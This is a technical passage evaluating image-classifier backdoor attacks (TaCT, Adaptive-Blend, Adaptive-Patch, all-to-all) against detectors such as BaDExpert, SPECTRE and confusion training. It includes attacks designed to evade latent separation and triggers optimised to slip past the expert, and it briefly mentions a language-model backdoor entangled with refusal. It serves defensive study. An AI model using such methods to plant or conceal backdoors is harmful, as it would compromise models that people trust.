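SPECTRE missed plain Blend and TaCT completely, so its failure against Adaptive-Blend is not evidence that the adaptive design worked here. It deletes images from only one of the 43 classes and may have picked the wrong one. Activation Clustering gives better evidence, because it removed most of Blend's payload samples and none of Adaptive-Blend's. Spectral Signatures also removed fewer payload samples for Adaptive-Blend than for Blend, but it deleted about 18% of the clean images in both cases. Qi and colleagues note in their later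 work on confusion training that latent separation varies between datasets.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all of Blend's payload samples and none of Adaptive-Blend's. Adaptive-Blend's ASR was only 60.8%, even though Qi and colleagues had replaced the cartoon with random noise to strengthen the trigger. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed nothing from any attack on this dataset, including the ordinary ones.

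The results also depend on the network architecture. The main experiments used a ResNet-20, whose latent representation has 64 dimensions. CIFAR-10 was also tested with a VGG-16, which has 512. SPECTRE again removed none of the payload samples of either adaptive attack, but the simpler Spectral Signatures removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's. With a third network, MobileNet-V2, Spectral Signatures removed about 3%. A defender who tries only the most advanced clustering method could miss an attack that an older one partly detects.

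### How the design differs from TaCT

TaCT chooses its cover samples by class, so the network can learn the labelling rule exactly, and the rule also applies at test time. The adaptive attacks have no source class, and their random labels affect only training. At test time, the full trigger should make the network classify every image as the target class, as in an ordinary single-target attack.

Qi and colleagues tested whether TaCT could hide its payload samples if it kept its labelling by class but used the four triggers from their Adaptive-Patch attack and two cover samples for every payload sample. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed 90.0% of the payload samples when there were 50, and 99.3% when there were 150. It removed less than 7% for both adaptive attacks at every number of payload samples tested. Random labelling across all classes therefore seems essential for hiding them. A likely reason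 is that TaCT's payload samples all show the same kind of object, so they still resemble one another when their triggers differ.

TaCT's payload samples formed a clear cluster when Qi and colleagues trained with standard data augmentation, contrary to Tang and colleagues' findings. Whether TaCT appears to defeat latent separation therefore depends partly on how the defender trains the model.

At test time, Adaptive-Patch behaves much like an ordinary backdoor. STRIP caught 99.9% of its triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 10%, although it had failed against TaCT. The attacker can avoid this by using a less conspicuous trigger, but the attack then succeeds less often. With a single patch, STRIP caught only 5.3% of triggered inputs, and the ASR was 25.6%. STRIP caught just 7.4% of Adaptive-Blend's triggered inputs, but it also caught only 14.3% of plain Blend's.

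Low latent separation doesn't show that the backdoor needs the features used to recognise frogs or airplanes, and Qi and colleagues did not test what happens to the backdoor when a model loses its normal functionality. A later result suggests that the backdoor and the class features remain at least partly separable. The detector in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) relies on separating information about the backdoor from the target class's own features, and it detected Adaptive-Blend with 98% accuracy.

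An attacker who controls training can connect the backdoor to normal classification more directly. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) strengthened both adaptive attacks by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. The paper's defence still suppressed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6% on average. The paper attributes this drop to the entanglement of the two tasks, which were less tightly coupled when the attacks used poisoned data alone.

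## Working out whether erasure will remove the backdoor too

To predict whether a backdoor will survive erasure, a tester has to know how much class information the backdoor needs and whether that information comes from the parts of the network that erasure changes. The tester can work out the amount from the attack's rule alone, but the source depends on the trained weights.

### How much class information each attack needs

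A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that the trigger is present and that all ten classes are equally likely. The attack's rule divides the classes into groups and treats each group differently. If group i contains a share pᵢ of the images, the rule needs

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits of information about the class. A single-target attack has only one group, so H = 0. TaCT with one source class has to separate that class from the other nine:

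H = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

All-to-all poisoning has ten groups of one class each, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The all-to-X attacks of Wang, Tian and colleagues lie in between.

| Attack, with the trigger present | Groups of classes | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single-target attack | all ten together | 0 |
| Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch at test time | all ten together | 0 |
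| TaCT, one source class | 1 and 9 | 0.47 |
| All-to-X, two targets | 5 and 5 | 1.00 |
| All-to-X, five targets | five pairs | 2.32 |
| All-to-all | ten single classes | 3.32 |

These figures follow from the labelling rules and were not measured on trained networks. They are the least information a perfect attack could use, and a real network may use more. They also depend on the number of classes. With 43 equally likely classes, TaCT with one source class would need only 0.16 bits, and all-to-all poisoning would need 5.43 bits.

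An attack that sometimes fails needs less. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, an all-to-all attack on ten classes with success rate a needs at least

log₂ 10 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 9

bits, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a). At a success rate of 89%, about what Xie and colleagues measured for their all-to-all model, the minimum is 2.47 bits. Even an imperfect all-to-all attack therefore needs most of the class information.

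If erasure destroys class information, the adaptive attacks should be no harder for BaDExpert to detect than an ordinary single-target attack. TaCT should be somewhat harder, and all-to-all poisoning should be the hardest. BaDExpert's published AUROCs follow this order, but the differences between them are small.

The prediction for TaCT is the least certain, because the model needs the 0.47 bits to restrict the trigger to the source class, and the attack still succeeds on source-class images if erasure makes the trigger work on every class. In the earlier example, a box adds 6 to the score for "speed limit" and subtracts 6 from the score for "stop". If a clean stop sign scores 4 for "stop", 5 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit" after erasure, the expert wrongly answers "yield". Adding the box changes the scores to −2, 5 and 6, so the expert still answers "speed limit". The backdoor survives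 in this network only if the box raises "speed limit" above the new wrong answer, so it would have failed if erasure had raised "yield" to 8. A network with a feature that responds only to a box and a stop sign together would lose the backdoor as soon as it stopped recognising stop signs.

### What dependence costs the detector

BaDExpert's hard agreement rule rejects an input when the expert B and the original model M give the same answer. Xie and colleagues define an ideal expert by two conditional probabilities, which are closely related to the detector's error rates. For a triggered image x′ with intended label t, and a clean image x with true class y,

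TPR = P( B(x′) = t | M(x′) = t )

FPR = P( B(x) = y | M(x) = y )

The TPR is thus the share of working triggers that survive erasure. Both rates leave out inputs on which M fails. The estimates that follow extend these definitions and do not come from the BaDExpert paper.

Suppose the expert classifies a clean image correctly only if M did so too. Then

FPR ≈ CA of B / CA of M

and in the same way the TPR is roughly the expert's ASR divided by the original's. Now take two invented backdoors in models whose clean accuracy falls from 94% to 45% during erasure. The FPR is 45/94, or 47.9%, in both cases. One backdoor is independent of normal functionality and keeps 99% of its success. The other is fully dependent, and its success falls in the same proportion as clean accuracy.

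| | Independent backdoor | Fully dependent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected out of 1,000 working triggered inputs | 990 | 479 |
| Rejected out of 1,000 correctly classified clean images | 479 | 479 |
| AUROC of the hard rule | 75.6% | 50% |

The hard rule gives only two scores, so its AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, with ties counted as half. For the dependent backdoor, the detector rejects triggered and clean inputs at the same rate, which is no better than chance.

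Partly dependent backdoors fall between these cases. Let r be the expert's clean accuracy divided by the original's. Assume that a share d of the working triggers fails as often as clean classification does, and that all the others survive. Then

TPR − FPR = (1 − d)(1 − r)

With d = 0.5 and the accuracies above, the TPR is 73.9% and the AUROC is 63.0%. Under the formula, stronger erasure (a smaller r) improves the detection of an independent backdoor, but when d = 1 the difference is zero however much normal functionality the defender erases.

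The full BaDExpert detector can do better than these estimates because it also uses the expert's confidence and the auxiliary model. A fully dependent backdoor should defeat the hard rule, but the full detector may still do better than chance.

Xie and colleagues published the figures needed for this calculation in a test of natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a pattern that makes a model trained only on clean data assign nearly all images to one class. It works through features the model learned for normal classification.

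| Data set | Clean accuracy, original → expert | ASR, original → expert | Estimated TPR | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% → 44.8% | 99.2% → 95.3% | 96.1% | 47.6% |
| GTSRB | 96.8% → 41.0% | 99.3% → 83.0% | 83.6% | 42.4% |

The two estimated columns use the formulas above. They imply that d is about 0.07 for CIFAR-10 and 0.28 for GTSRB, so most of the backdoor survived even though the model had learned it together with its normal classes. It may have survived because the pattern activates the target class's features much more strongly than real images do.

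Natural backdoors can also depend on normal functionality, even though their bit count is zero. The count is zero because they have a single target and need no information about the image's own class, but they rely on the features the model uses to recognise the target class.

### Dependence in the data and in the weights

Two networks can follow the same all-to-all rule perfectly and respond differently to erasure. The following invented example uses the labels from the BaDExpert test. The CIFAR-10 classes are numbered from 0 to 9, so birds are 2, cats are 3 and deer are 4. The attack moves labels one place back, so the original model labels a triggered cat as 2. BaDExpert's mislabelling moves labels one place forward, so the expert learns to label a clean cat as 4.

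Suppose the original model first computes a class code c, which is 3 for a cat. It outputs c if there is no trigger and c − 1 if there is one. Erasure could produce the wrong labels by changing the code, so that a cat has the code 4. The expert then labels a clean cat as 4, as intended, but it labels a triggered cat as 4 − 1 = 3. This differs from the original model's output of 2, so the detector accepts the input and the attack succeeds.

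Another network might use a separate mapping from images to labels for triggered inputs. If erasure changes only the clean mapping, the expert still outputs 2 for a triggered cat image, and the detector flags the image.

However, sharing a class code is not enough to defeat the detector. Erasure could leave the code at 3 and change only the final step for clean images, from c to c + 1, so the triggered answer would still be c − 1 = 2.

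| What erasure changes | Expert on a clean cat | Expert on a triggered cat | Original on a triggered cat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared class code | 4 | 3 | 2 | accepted |
| The clean mapping, with a separate triggered mapping | 4 | 2 | 2 | rejected |
| Only the final clean step, with a shared code | 4 | 2 | 2 | rejected |

When erasure changes the shared code, the expert's ASR is zero, but the trigger still changes its answer from "deer" to "cat". A tester who recorded only the ASR would conclude that erasure had removed the backdoor. Counting the expert's answers separately for each true class would show that triggered images still get a consistent label, one place away from the attacker's.

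In all three cases, the expert has a clean accuracy of 0%, but its wrong answers still identify the class exactly, so they contain the full 3.32 bits. Low clean accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost class information, because a model trained on labels shifted by one place only has to rename the classes. Training on random wrong labels puts more pressure on the model to lose the information. If it learned to give each of the nine wrong classes the same probability, an answer drawn from those probabilities would contain only log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 = 0.15 bits about the true class.

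The choice between shifted and random labels could matter for all-to-all poisoning. Xie and colleagues found that the two worked about equally well against a range of attacks, but a single-target backdoor doesn't depend on the true class. The result might differ for an all-to-all backdoor, since random labels may destroy more of the class information it uses.

The SEAM experiments provide some indirect evidence about which parts of a network erasure changes. Forgetting changed the layers near the output most and the early layers little, so a class code computed before those last layers might survive. A defender can also restrict the changes deliberately. *UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) freezes the first 40% to 50% of the layers during erasure, because clean and triggered images are likely to share low-level features such as edges and textures.

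UMA also erases one class at a time. For each class k, it lowers the model's score for k on images of that class to the average score that other images get for k, while trying to keep the model's answers on other classes unchanged. It then searches for a trigger that makes the model classify images from the other classes as k. This kind of erasure would preserve more of the information that an all-to-all backdoor needs. If the trigger makes the model classify frogs as horses, erasing "horse" should leave it able to recognise frogs. But Zhao and colleagues designed UMA for single-target attacks, so, like Neural Cleanse, it looks for one trigger that works on every other class, and that search can't use the preserved information.

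### Removing the backdoor is the opposite test

Most research on where backdoors lie in the weights aims to remove the backdoor while keeping normal functionality. BaDExpert has to remove normal functionality while keeping the backdoor, and success at one task does not imply success at the other. In the earlier example of a network with a shared class code, suppose a trigger detector subtracts 1 from the code. Deleting the detector removes the backdoor and leaves clean predictions unchanged, but damaging the class code disrupts both functions because the backdoor depends on normal functionality.

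Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They found that attacks designed to hide in the images or in the latent representations still produce prominent backdoor neurons, which make them vulnerable to defences that work on the weights. They count TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch among the attacks that hide in the latent representations. Mixing trigger and class in the training data therefore need not mix them thoroughly in the weights. However, this is limited evidence about erasure, because a prominent neuron might only detect the trigger while the backdoor still relies on other neurons for the image's class.

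An attacker who controls training can make the backdoor less concentrated. Xu and colleagues' Grond attack does this by repeatedly pruning the most suspicious neurons during training, which spreads the backdoor over many others. Backdoor and clean neurons can also occur in the same filter. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) calls these filters "hybrid". Pruning one increases the loss on both the backdoor and clean tasks.

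*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tests separation across all the weights. It hypothesises that a backdoored model's behaviour divides into a clean task and a triggered task, each with its own change to the pre-trained weights. The method estimates the triggered task's change by fine-tuning the suspect model further, then subtracts it. For common attacks on vision foundation models (large, general-purpose image models), this removed the backdoor without compromising clean knowledge. If the two changes were completely separate, the backdoor should also survive the removal of the clean task, but subtracting the backdoor does not test this directly.

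In language models, removing a backdoor can damage normal behaviour. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds a backdoor direction by comparing a layer's average activations on triggered and ordinary inputs. Removing that direction from the weights also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because the backdoor overlapped with directions that control refusal. The paper therefore uses edits that protect the refusal directions. Because of this overlap, erasing the refusal behaviour might well damage the backdoor too.

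### Measures of task similarity

Some of the researchers who designed TaCT later proposed a general measure of how similar a backdoor is to the normal task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, treat each task as a probability distribution over images and labels. The primary task contains ordinary images with correct labels, and the backdoor task also contains triggered images with the attacker's label. The backdoor distance between the two distributions D and D′ is

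d(D, D′) = sup over h of ( E_D[h] − E_D′[h] )

where h is any function that gives an image and its label a score between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if some function separates them perfectly. Similarity is 1 − d.

To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of images the trigger affects and by β, which sets how often triggered images occur. They then compare this normalised distance with detectability, defined as 2 · |accuracy − 0.5| for the best of six detectors at telling backdoored models from clean ones. Guessing gives a detectability of 0. The results for CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning of the source class, were:

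| Attack | Normalised distance | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SIG | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Composite, which mixes two ordinary images | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Wasserstein Backdoor, which makes triggered and clean representations similar | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| TSA, designed to reduce the distance | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Across all six attacks and four data sets, the correlation was 0.98. Most of the values are close to 1, so the correlation depends heavily on the two attacks with lower distances. A second experiment gives better support. When Tang and colleagues varied the distance of TSA backdoors in nine steps on CIFAR-10, the correlation was again 0.98.

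The distance predicts detectability well but measures dependence on class recognition poorly. Every backdoor in the table has one source class and one target, so each rule needs the same class information, yet the distances range from 0.37 to 1.00. Attacks that need different amounts of class information can also have similar distances. By the paper's estimates, images with the BadNets patch are about 400 times rarer in ordinary data than their clean originals. If we extend the definition to several targets, we can calculate that at β = 0.1 the normalised distance for such a patch stays near 0.9 or above, whatever labels the attacker chooses. A single-target attack, which needs no class information, would therefore get almost the same value as an all-to-all attack, which needs 3.32 bits.

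TSA also suggests another way erasure could remove a backdoor. It trains the model to divide its confidence on triggered images between the target and the true class, giving the target 60% and the true class 40% at one setting. A small change to the weights could reverse such a narrow lead, even if the backdoor made little use of class recognition. This is a conjecture, because none of the six detectors uses erasure. Tang and colleagues report that methods for unlearning or disabling backdoors had little effect on backdoors with small distances, which may count against the conjecture, but they describe their work on these methods as a first step.

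*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) measures the difference in weights directly, by subtracting the weights of a clean model from those of a backdoored one fine-tuned for the same task. It also studies how this difference interacts with the weight changes for other tasks. A tester who plants their own backdoor can train both models, but a defender with a single downloaded model has no clean version to subtract.

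*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) measures overlap at one layer. It compares the weights with and without the backdoor to find the backdoor's direction s, a vector of length 1, and then calculates for each clean image

overlap = |s · x| / ‖x‖

where x is the list of features that enters the layer. If x has length 10 and a component of 1 along s, the overlap is 0.1. A value of zero means that clean features have no component in the backdoor's direction.

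This is close to the quantity that matters in the linear argument for erasure, where training on a mislabelled clean image z changes the trigger's effect in proportion to z · v. A low overlap would suggest that updates to that layer leave a fixed push towards one target mostly intact. It would be much weaker evidence about an all-to-all backdoor, which can fail even with its trigger detector intact because erasure has changed the class code.

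## What the published tests show, and how to run a better one

Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert on CIFAR-10 against all four attacks and natural backdoors. Judging by the class information each attack needs, its AUROC should be highest for the two adaptive attacks, lower for TaCT and lowest for all-to-all poisoning.

| Backdoor | ASR before defence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 ordinary attacks | 97.2% | 99.0% |
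| Adaptive-Blend | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| TaCT | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| All-to-all | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| Natural backdoor | 99.2% | 92.3% |

The four attacks follow the predicted order, but this is weak support. Two of the 24 possible orders fit the prediction, so random values would fit one time in 12. The differences are also small compared with those between ordinary attacks. ISSBA, a single-target attack, had an AUROC of 96.1% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three runs. That is lower than TaCT's AUROC and only 0.6 points above that of all-to-all poisoning. Xie and colleagues give no standard deviations for the dependent attacks, so all-to-all poisoning may be no harder to detect than the hardest ordinary attack.

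The choice of network may also have helped the defence. Xie and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million weights, whereas the main experiments on the adaptive attacks used a ResNet-20 with about 270,000. Qi and colleagues, in their work on confusion training, found much stronger latent separation for Adaptive-Blend in the larger network. SPECTRE detected 90.2% of that attack's poisoned samples in the larger network and 6.9% in the smaller one, compared with 77.8% and 0% for Adaptive-Patch. The two adaptive attacks may therefore have behaved more like ordinary backdoors in the BaDExpert tests than their designers intended.

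### Natural backdoors

Natural backdoors are patterns that an attacker can find in a clean model and use as triggers, without interfering with training. Xie and colleagues included them because they are closely tied to the model's normal functionality.

Erasure still left most of the backdoor in place, with an ASR of 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.0% on GTSRB. The table shows the earlier estimates for the hard agreement rule, converted to AUROCs, alongside the published results for the full detector.

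| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule, estimated | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| Hard rule, if the whole backdoor had survived erasure | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Full detector, published | 92.3% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the partial loss of the backdoor lowered the hard rule's score by only about two points, but the full detector scored almost seven points below its average for ordinary attacks. On GTSRB, the backdoor lost more of its success during erasure, but the full detector did about equally well on both data sets. Damage to the backdoor during erasure therefore doesn't explain the low AUROCs well.

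The auxiliary model, M′, is a more likely cause. Fine-tuning on clean images tends to weaken a backdoor planted by poisoned data, but a natural backdoor comes from clean data, so training on more clean data is unlikely to weaken it. M′ would then often agree with the original model on triggered inputs, making them look harmless. Scoring M′ alone on these inputs would test this explanation.

### How much of the result comes from the expert

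The auxiliary model could also account for most of BaDExpert's success against all-to-all poisoning. In this test, the attack moves each label one place back, so the original model M labels a triggered frog "dog". Suppose that fine-tuning has completely removed the backdoor from M′, which then labels the same image "frog". The two models disagree on every working trigger. They also disagree on about 15% of the clean images that M classifies correctly, because M′ has a clean accuracy of about 80%, compared with 94% for M. A detector that rejected an input whenever they disagreed would have an AUROC of

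(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 = (1 + 1 − 0.15) / 2 = 92.5%

without using an expert at all. Using the confidence of M′ could raise this further. Against Blend, M′ alone reached 96.4%, almost the same as the expert's 96.8%.

Fine-tuning may or may not remove an all-to-all backdoor, but there is evidence that it works against the other three attacks. In tests by Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation, which begins with the same kind of fine-tuning, reduced the ASR to 7.5% for both TaCT and Adaptive-Blend, and to 11.1% for Adaptive-Patch.

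Xie and colleagues tested the expert on its own against Blend, but not against TaCT or all-to-all poisoning. Their results therefore show that the combined detector can resist those two attacks, but not that erasure isolated the backdoor in either case.

### Why a high AUROC doesn't settle how many attacks pass

Blend has an AUROC of 99.2%, yet 11.4% of its triggered inputs still succeed when BaDExpert runs at a false positive rate of 1%. Let A be the AUROC and f the false positive rate at which the detector runs. The share of working triggers that it catches must lie between two limits:

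(A − (1 − f)) / f ≤ TPR ≤ A / (1 − f)

with values below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. The lower limit describes a detector that ranks its missed triggers only just below the threshold. The upper limit describes one that ranks them below every clean image. For f = 1%, the published AUROCs allow these values of the remaining ASR:

| Backdoor | AUROC | Lowest possible ASR | Highest possible ASR |
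|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.6% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 99.2% | 0% | 79.5% |
| TaCT | 97.5% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| All-to-all | 95.5% | 3.2% | 89.1% |
| Natural backdoor | 92.3% | 6.7% | 99.2% |

A real detector is unlikely to reach the upper extremes, but we can't tell from the AUROC alone whether BaDExpert meets the 20% standard against any of these five backdoors. Xie and colleagues don't report the remaining ASR for those attacks.

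The limits also assume that both measures use the same images, but in the BaDExpert experiments Xie and colleagues computed ASR on standard test images and AUROC on a noisy, augmented set. After defence, ISSBA had an ASR of 1.1%, so the detector caught about 98.9% of its working triggers. On the same images, the AUROC would have to be at least 97.9%, but the reported value is 96.1%, so the difference in images evidently matters. The noise may have disturbed ISSBA's faint trigger, although they didn't test this.

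A tester who looks only at AUROC can also miss how much a defence's results vary between runs. For Blend, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for AUROC but 6.5 points for the remaining ASR.

### Triggers chosen to avoid the expert

An attacker can also try to defeat BaDExpert without making the backdoor depend on normal functionality, most simply by using a weaker trigger at test time. Xie and colleagues tried this with Blend, and it helped the attacker little. Lowering the cartoon's opacity from 20% to 15% reduced the AUROC only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but the ASR fell from 90.6% to 51.6%.

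Xie and colleagues ran a more serious test in eight settings for each of two ordinary backdoors. The attacker in this test knows the defence, has the backdoored model, and replaces the original trigger with one optimised to work on that model without activating the expert.

| Original backdoor | Mean ASR | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC | ASR in that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 73.5% | 87.0% | 57.2% | 94.5% |
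| Blend | 68.9% | 57.6% | 36.4% | 96.7% |

The paper's main table of adaptive attacks includes only the patch version, with a mean of 87.0%. The Blend version, for which the detector did little better than chance on average, appears only in the appendix. In the worst Blend setting, the detector tended to score clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

The means also understate the threat, because attackers can choose the setting that works best for them. Four of the eight patch settings gave an AUROC of at least 99.8%, which raises the average considerably. The attack was also highly successful in the setting with the lowest AUROC.

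Xie and colleagues point out that evading the defence makes the attack either less successful or less stealthy. For the patch attack, the loss of stealth is clear. Their visibility measure sums the trigger's opacity over all pixels, and the replacement trigger scored 59.8 in the worst setting, compared with 9 for the original 3-by-3-pixel patch. The loss is less clear for Blend. A cartoon at 20% opacity over 1,024 pixels scores about 205, whereas the replacement scored 59.1 in the worst setting. The replacement could still be easier to see if its opacity is concentrated in a small area.

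These results show that the expert can fail even when the original backdoor is an ordinary one that survives erasure. One possible reason is that a backdoored model also responds to patterns the attacker never used in training, and that erasure affects some of those responses. Another is that the new trigger works through normal features, much like a natural backdoor. A tester could distinguish these explanations by running the same search on a clean model. If the search finds equally successful and visible triggers, the attack probably doesn't need the planted backdoor.

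### Results for the other defences

Confusion training has the most complete published results on TaCT and the two adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues ran each experiment three times and then retrained a model on the remaining data. The table gives standard deviations for the share of poisoned samples found.

| Data set | Attack | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged | ASR, before → after |
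|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 100% ± 0 | 1.5% | 99.6% → 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% ± 4.0 | 3.5% | 84.8% → 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch | 96.0% ± 2.4 | 2.8% | 100% → 1.4% |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 98.5% ± 1.6 | 2.4% | 99.8% → 1.9% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Blend | 98.3% ± 1.6 | 1.6% | 93.9% → 0.3% |
| GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch | 94.2% ± 2.2 | 2.6% | 53.4% → 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the method flagged more clean samples for the adaptive attacks than for ordinary ones, but it still removed enough poison to disable every backdoor. It also worked with only 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, though it flagged more of the clean images (17% to 21%). In that test, it found 84.3% of the Adaptive-Patch samples and 92.7% of the Adaptive-Blend samples. After retraining, the ASR was at most 2.1% and clean accuracy was still about 92%.

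Cover samples may fail to protect these attacks because the defence repeatedly removes high-loss samples. A cover sample has its true label, so a model that has lost its normal functionality should fit it poorly, and the defence should then remove it along with the clean images. In later rounds, nearly every remaining image with the trigger would have the target label, so the model could again predict that label from the trigger alone. This is an inference from how the defence works, and a tester could check it by counting the cover samples left after each round.

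This explanation doesn't apply to all-to-all poisoning, where the payload samples themselves need class information. Qi and colleagues did not include that attack in their main tests. They found that confusion training was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. They attribute the failures to those networks being harder to train.

**Anti-Backdoor Learning** does much worse. In the paper that introduced the adaptive attacks, Qi and colleagues had it isolate 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 500 images. Against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, none of the isolated images were payload samples. But against plain Blend, only 0.4% were, or about two images, which is close to what random selection would give. Even against the simple patch, the share was 4.2%, or about 21 of the 150 payload samples. The defence performed so poorly on ordinary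 attacks that this test is weak evidence about the adaptive design.

The later comparison by Qi and colleagues is more informative because in it the defence worked on plain Blend, reducing its ASR to 6.9%. The defence left an ASR of 95.1% for Adaptive-Blend, 99.0% for TaCT and 99.9% for Adaptive-Patch. Qi and colleagues explain that these attacks make the payload samples harder to fit, so the network no longer learns them first. However, an attack does not need to depend on the true class to defeat the defence. The ASR also stayed above 95% for Dynamic and ISSBA, which are single-target attacks without cover samples.

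Xu and colleagues tested four pruning defences on an Adaptive-Blend model with an ASR of 99.7%. Fine-Pruning and two others left the ASR between 67.7% and 99.6%. The fourth reduced it to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning relies on the backdoor surviving an erasure stage, which these figures don't show because they describe the repaired model. A tester should therefore measure the ASR both after the erasure stage and at the end.

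**SEAM** needs a different test because it is meant to destroy both normal classification and the backdoor. The main results of Zhu and colleagues don't establish what happens to an all-to-all backdoor. Forgetting might easily remove it by disrupting class recognition, but the recovery stage then restores class recognition. If the early layers still detect the trigger, the attack could return too. The tester therefore needs to measure ASR both immediately after forgetting and after recovery.

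There seems to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026 of BaDExpert's tests on dependent backdoors. Xie and Qi co-wrote the papers that introduced BaDExpert, confusion training, and the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks, so they know the attacks well and probably implemented them correctly. But a different group might tune the attacks harder or find settings where the defences fail.

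### Choosing and checking the attacks

A better test starts with backdoors whose dependence on normal class predictions the tester controls. For an all-to-all attack, the natural comparison is a single-target attack with the same patch, network and number of payload samples. For TaCT, it is a model trained on the same payload samples without the cover samples. Without these matched comparisons, a difference in the results could come from the trigger or the poisoning rate.

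The published attacks may not be the hardest to defend against. *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes a backdoor detector, combines cover samples and weaker training triggers with targets that depend on the source class. This could make the backdoor harder to learn early in training and dependent on class information. A defence that passes separate tests on Adaptive-Blend and all-to-all poisoning might still fail against the combination.

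Before running any defence, the tester should confirm that each attack works as intended:

- Clean accuracy should be close to that of a model trained without poison.
- TaCT should succeed on source-class images and rarely change the predictions for other triggered images. If it sends most of them to the target, the model has learned an ordinary single-target backdoor.
- An all-to-all model should give the intended label for every source class. A good average can hide one class on which the attack never worked.
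- Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch should show low latent separation in the network under test. If SPECTRE easily finds the payload samples, as it did in the ResNet-18, the test says little about the adaptive design.

The attack's label shift must also differ from the one used for erasure, and repeating erasure with random wrong labels gives a further check.

### Measuring the expert across learning rates

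The tester next builds several experts from each model, with learning rates from about 0.00005 to 0.005, the range over which Xie and colleagues measured the full detector's AUROC. For every expert, the tester records clean accuracy and ASR and plots both against the learning rate. For an independent backdoor, there should be a range of learning rates where clean accuracy is low and ASR is still high. For a fully dependent one, the two curves should fall together.

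A single number makes different models easier to compare. Let r be the expert's clean accuracy divided by the original's, and s the same ratio for ASR. Rearranging the earlier formula for partly dependent backdoors gives

d = (1 − s) / (1 − r)

where d is 0 if the backdoor survives completely and 1 if it fails as often as clean classification does. Suppose that erasure reduces clean accuracy from 94% to 45% and the ASR of an all-to-all attack from 89% to 60%. Then r = 0.479, s = 0.674 and d = 0.63. The value is unreliable when r is close to 1, because erasure has then hardly changed the model.

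The two curves can mislead without a count of the labels the expert gives to triggered and clean images. For example, a collapsed expert that assigns nearly every image to the target class would have a high ASR even if it ignored the trigger.

| Clean accuracy | ASR | Further observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few predictions changed | Erasure was too weak |
| Low | High | Clean images rarely get the attacker's label | The backdoor survived |
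| Low | High | Many clean images get the attacker's label | The expert collapsed onto the target class |
| Low | Low | A lower learning rate leaves a high ASR and a low clean accuracy | Erasure was too strong |
| Low | Low | The trigger still moves each class to another fixed label | Erasure changed a class code that the backdoor uses |
| Low | Low | No learning rate separates the curves | The backdoor is dependent or easily damaged |

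The tester can compare the clean and triggered versions of each image to distinguish the two explanations in the last row. Suppose an expert still classifies 450 of 1,000 clean images correctly. If the trigger works on 430 of those 450 but on only 30 of the other 550, the backdoor probably needs the same class information as normal classification. If it works on about 46% of the images in both groups, general damage to the trigger's effect is more likely. The test is less useful if the expert has merely renamed the classes.

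### Scoring the complete defence

The tester should score the expert, the auxiliary model and the full detector separately on the same images. If the expert's AUROC is about 50% and the full detector's is 95%, the defence works even though isolation fails. If the auxiliary model's AUROC is near 50% and the expert's is high, most of the detection performance comes from erasure. If the full detector does worse than one of its parts, the rule for combining the parts is unsuitable for that attack.

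This last failure occurs even with ordinary backdoors. Xie and colleagues paired the expert with repaired models from four other defences, and in three cases this lowered the AUROC against ISSBA. With the model from Neural Attention Distillation, the AUROC fell from 98.0% to 95.1%. The average over 12 attacks improved, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss the drop.

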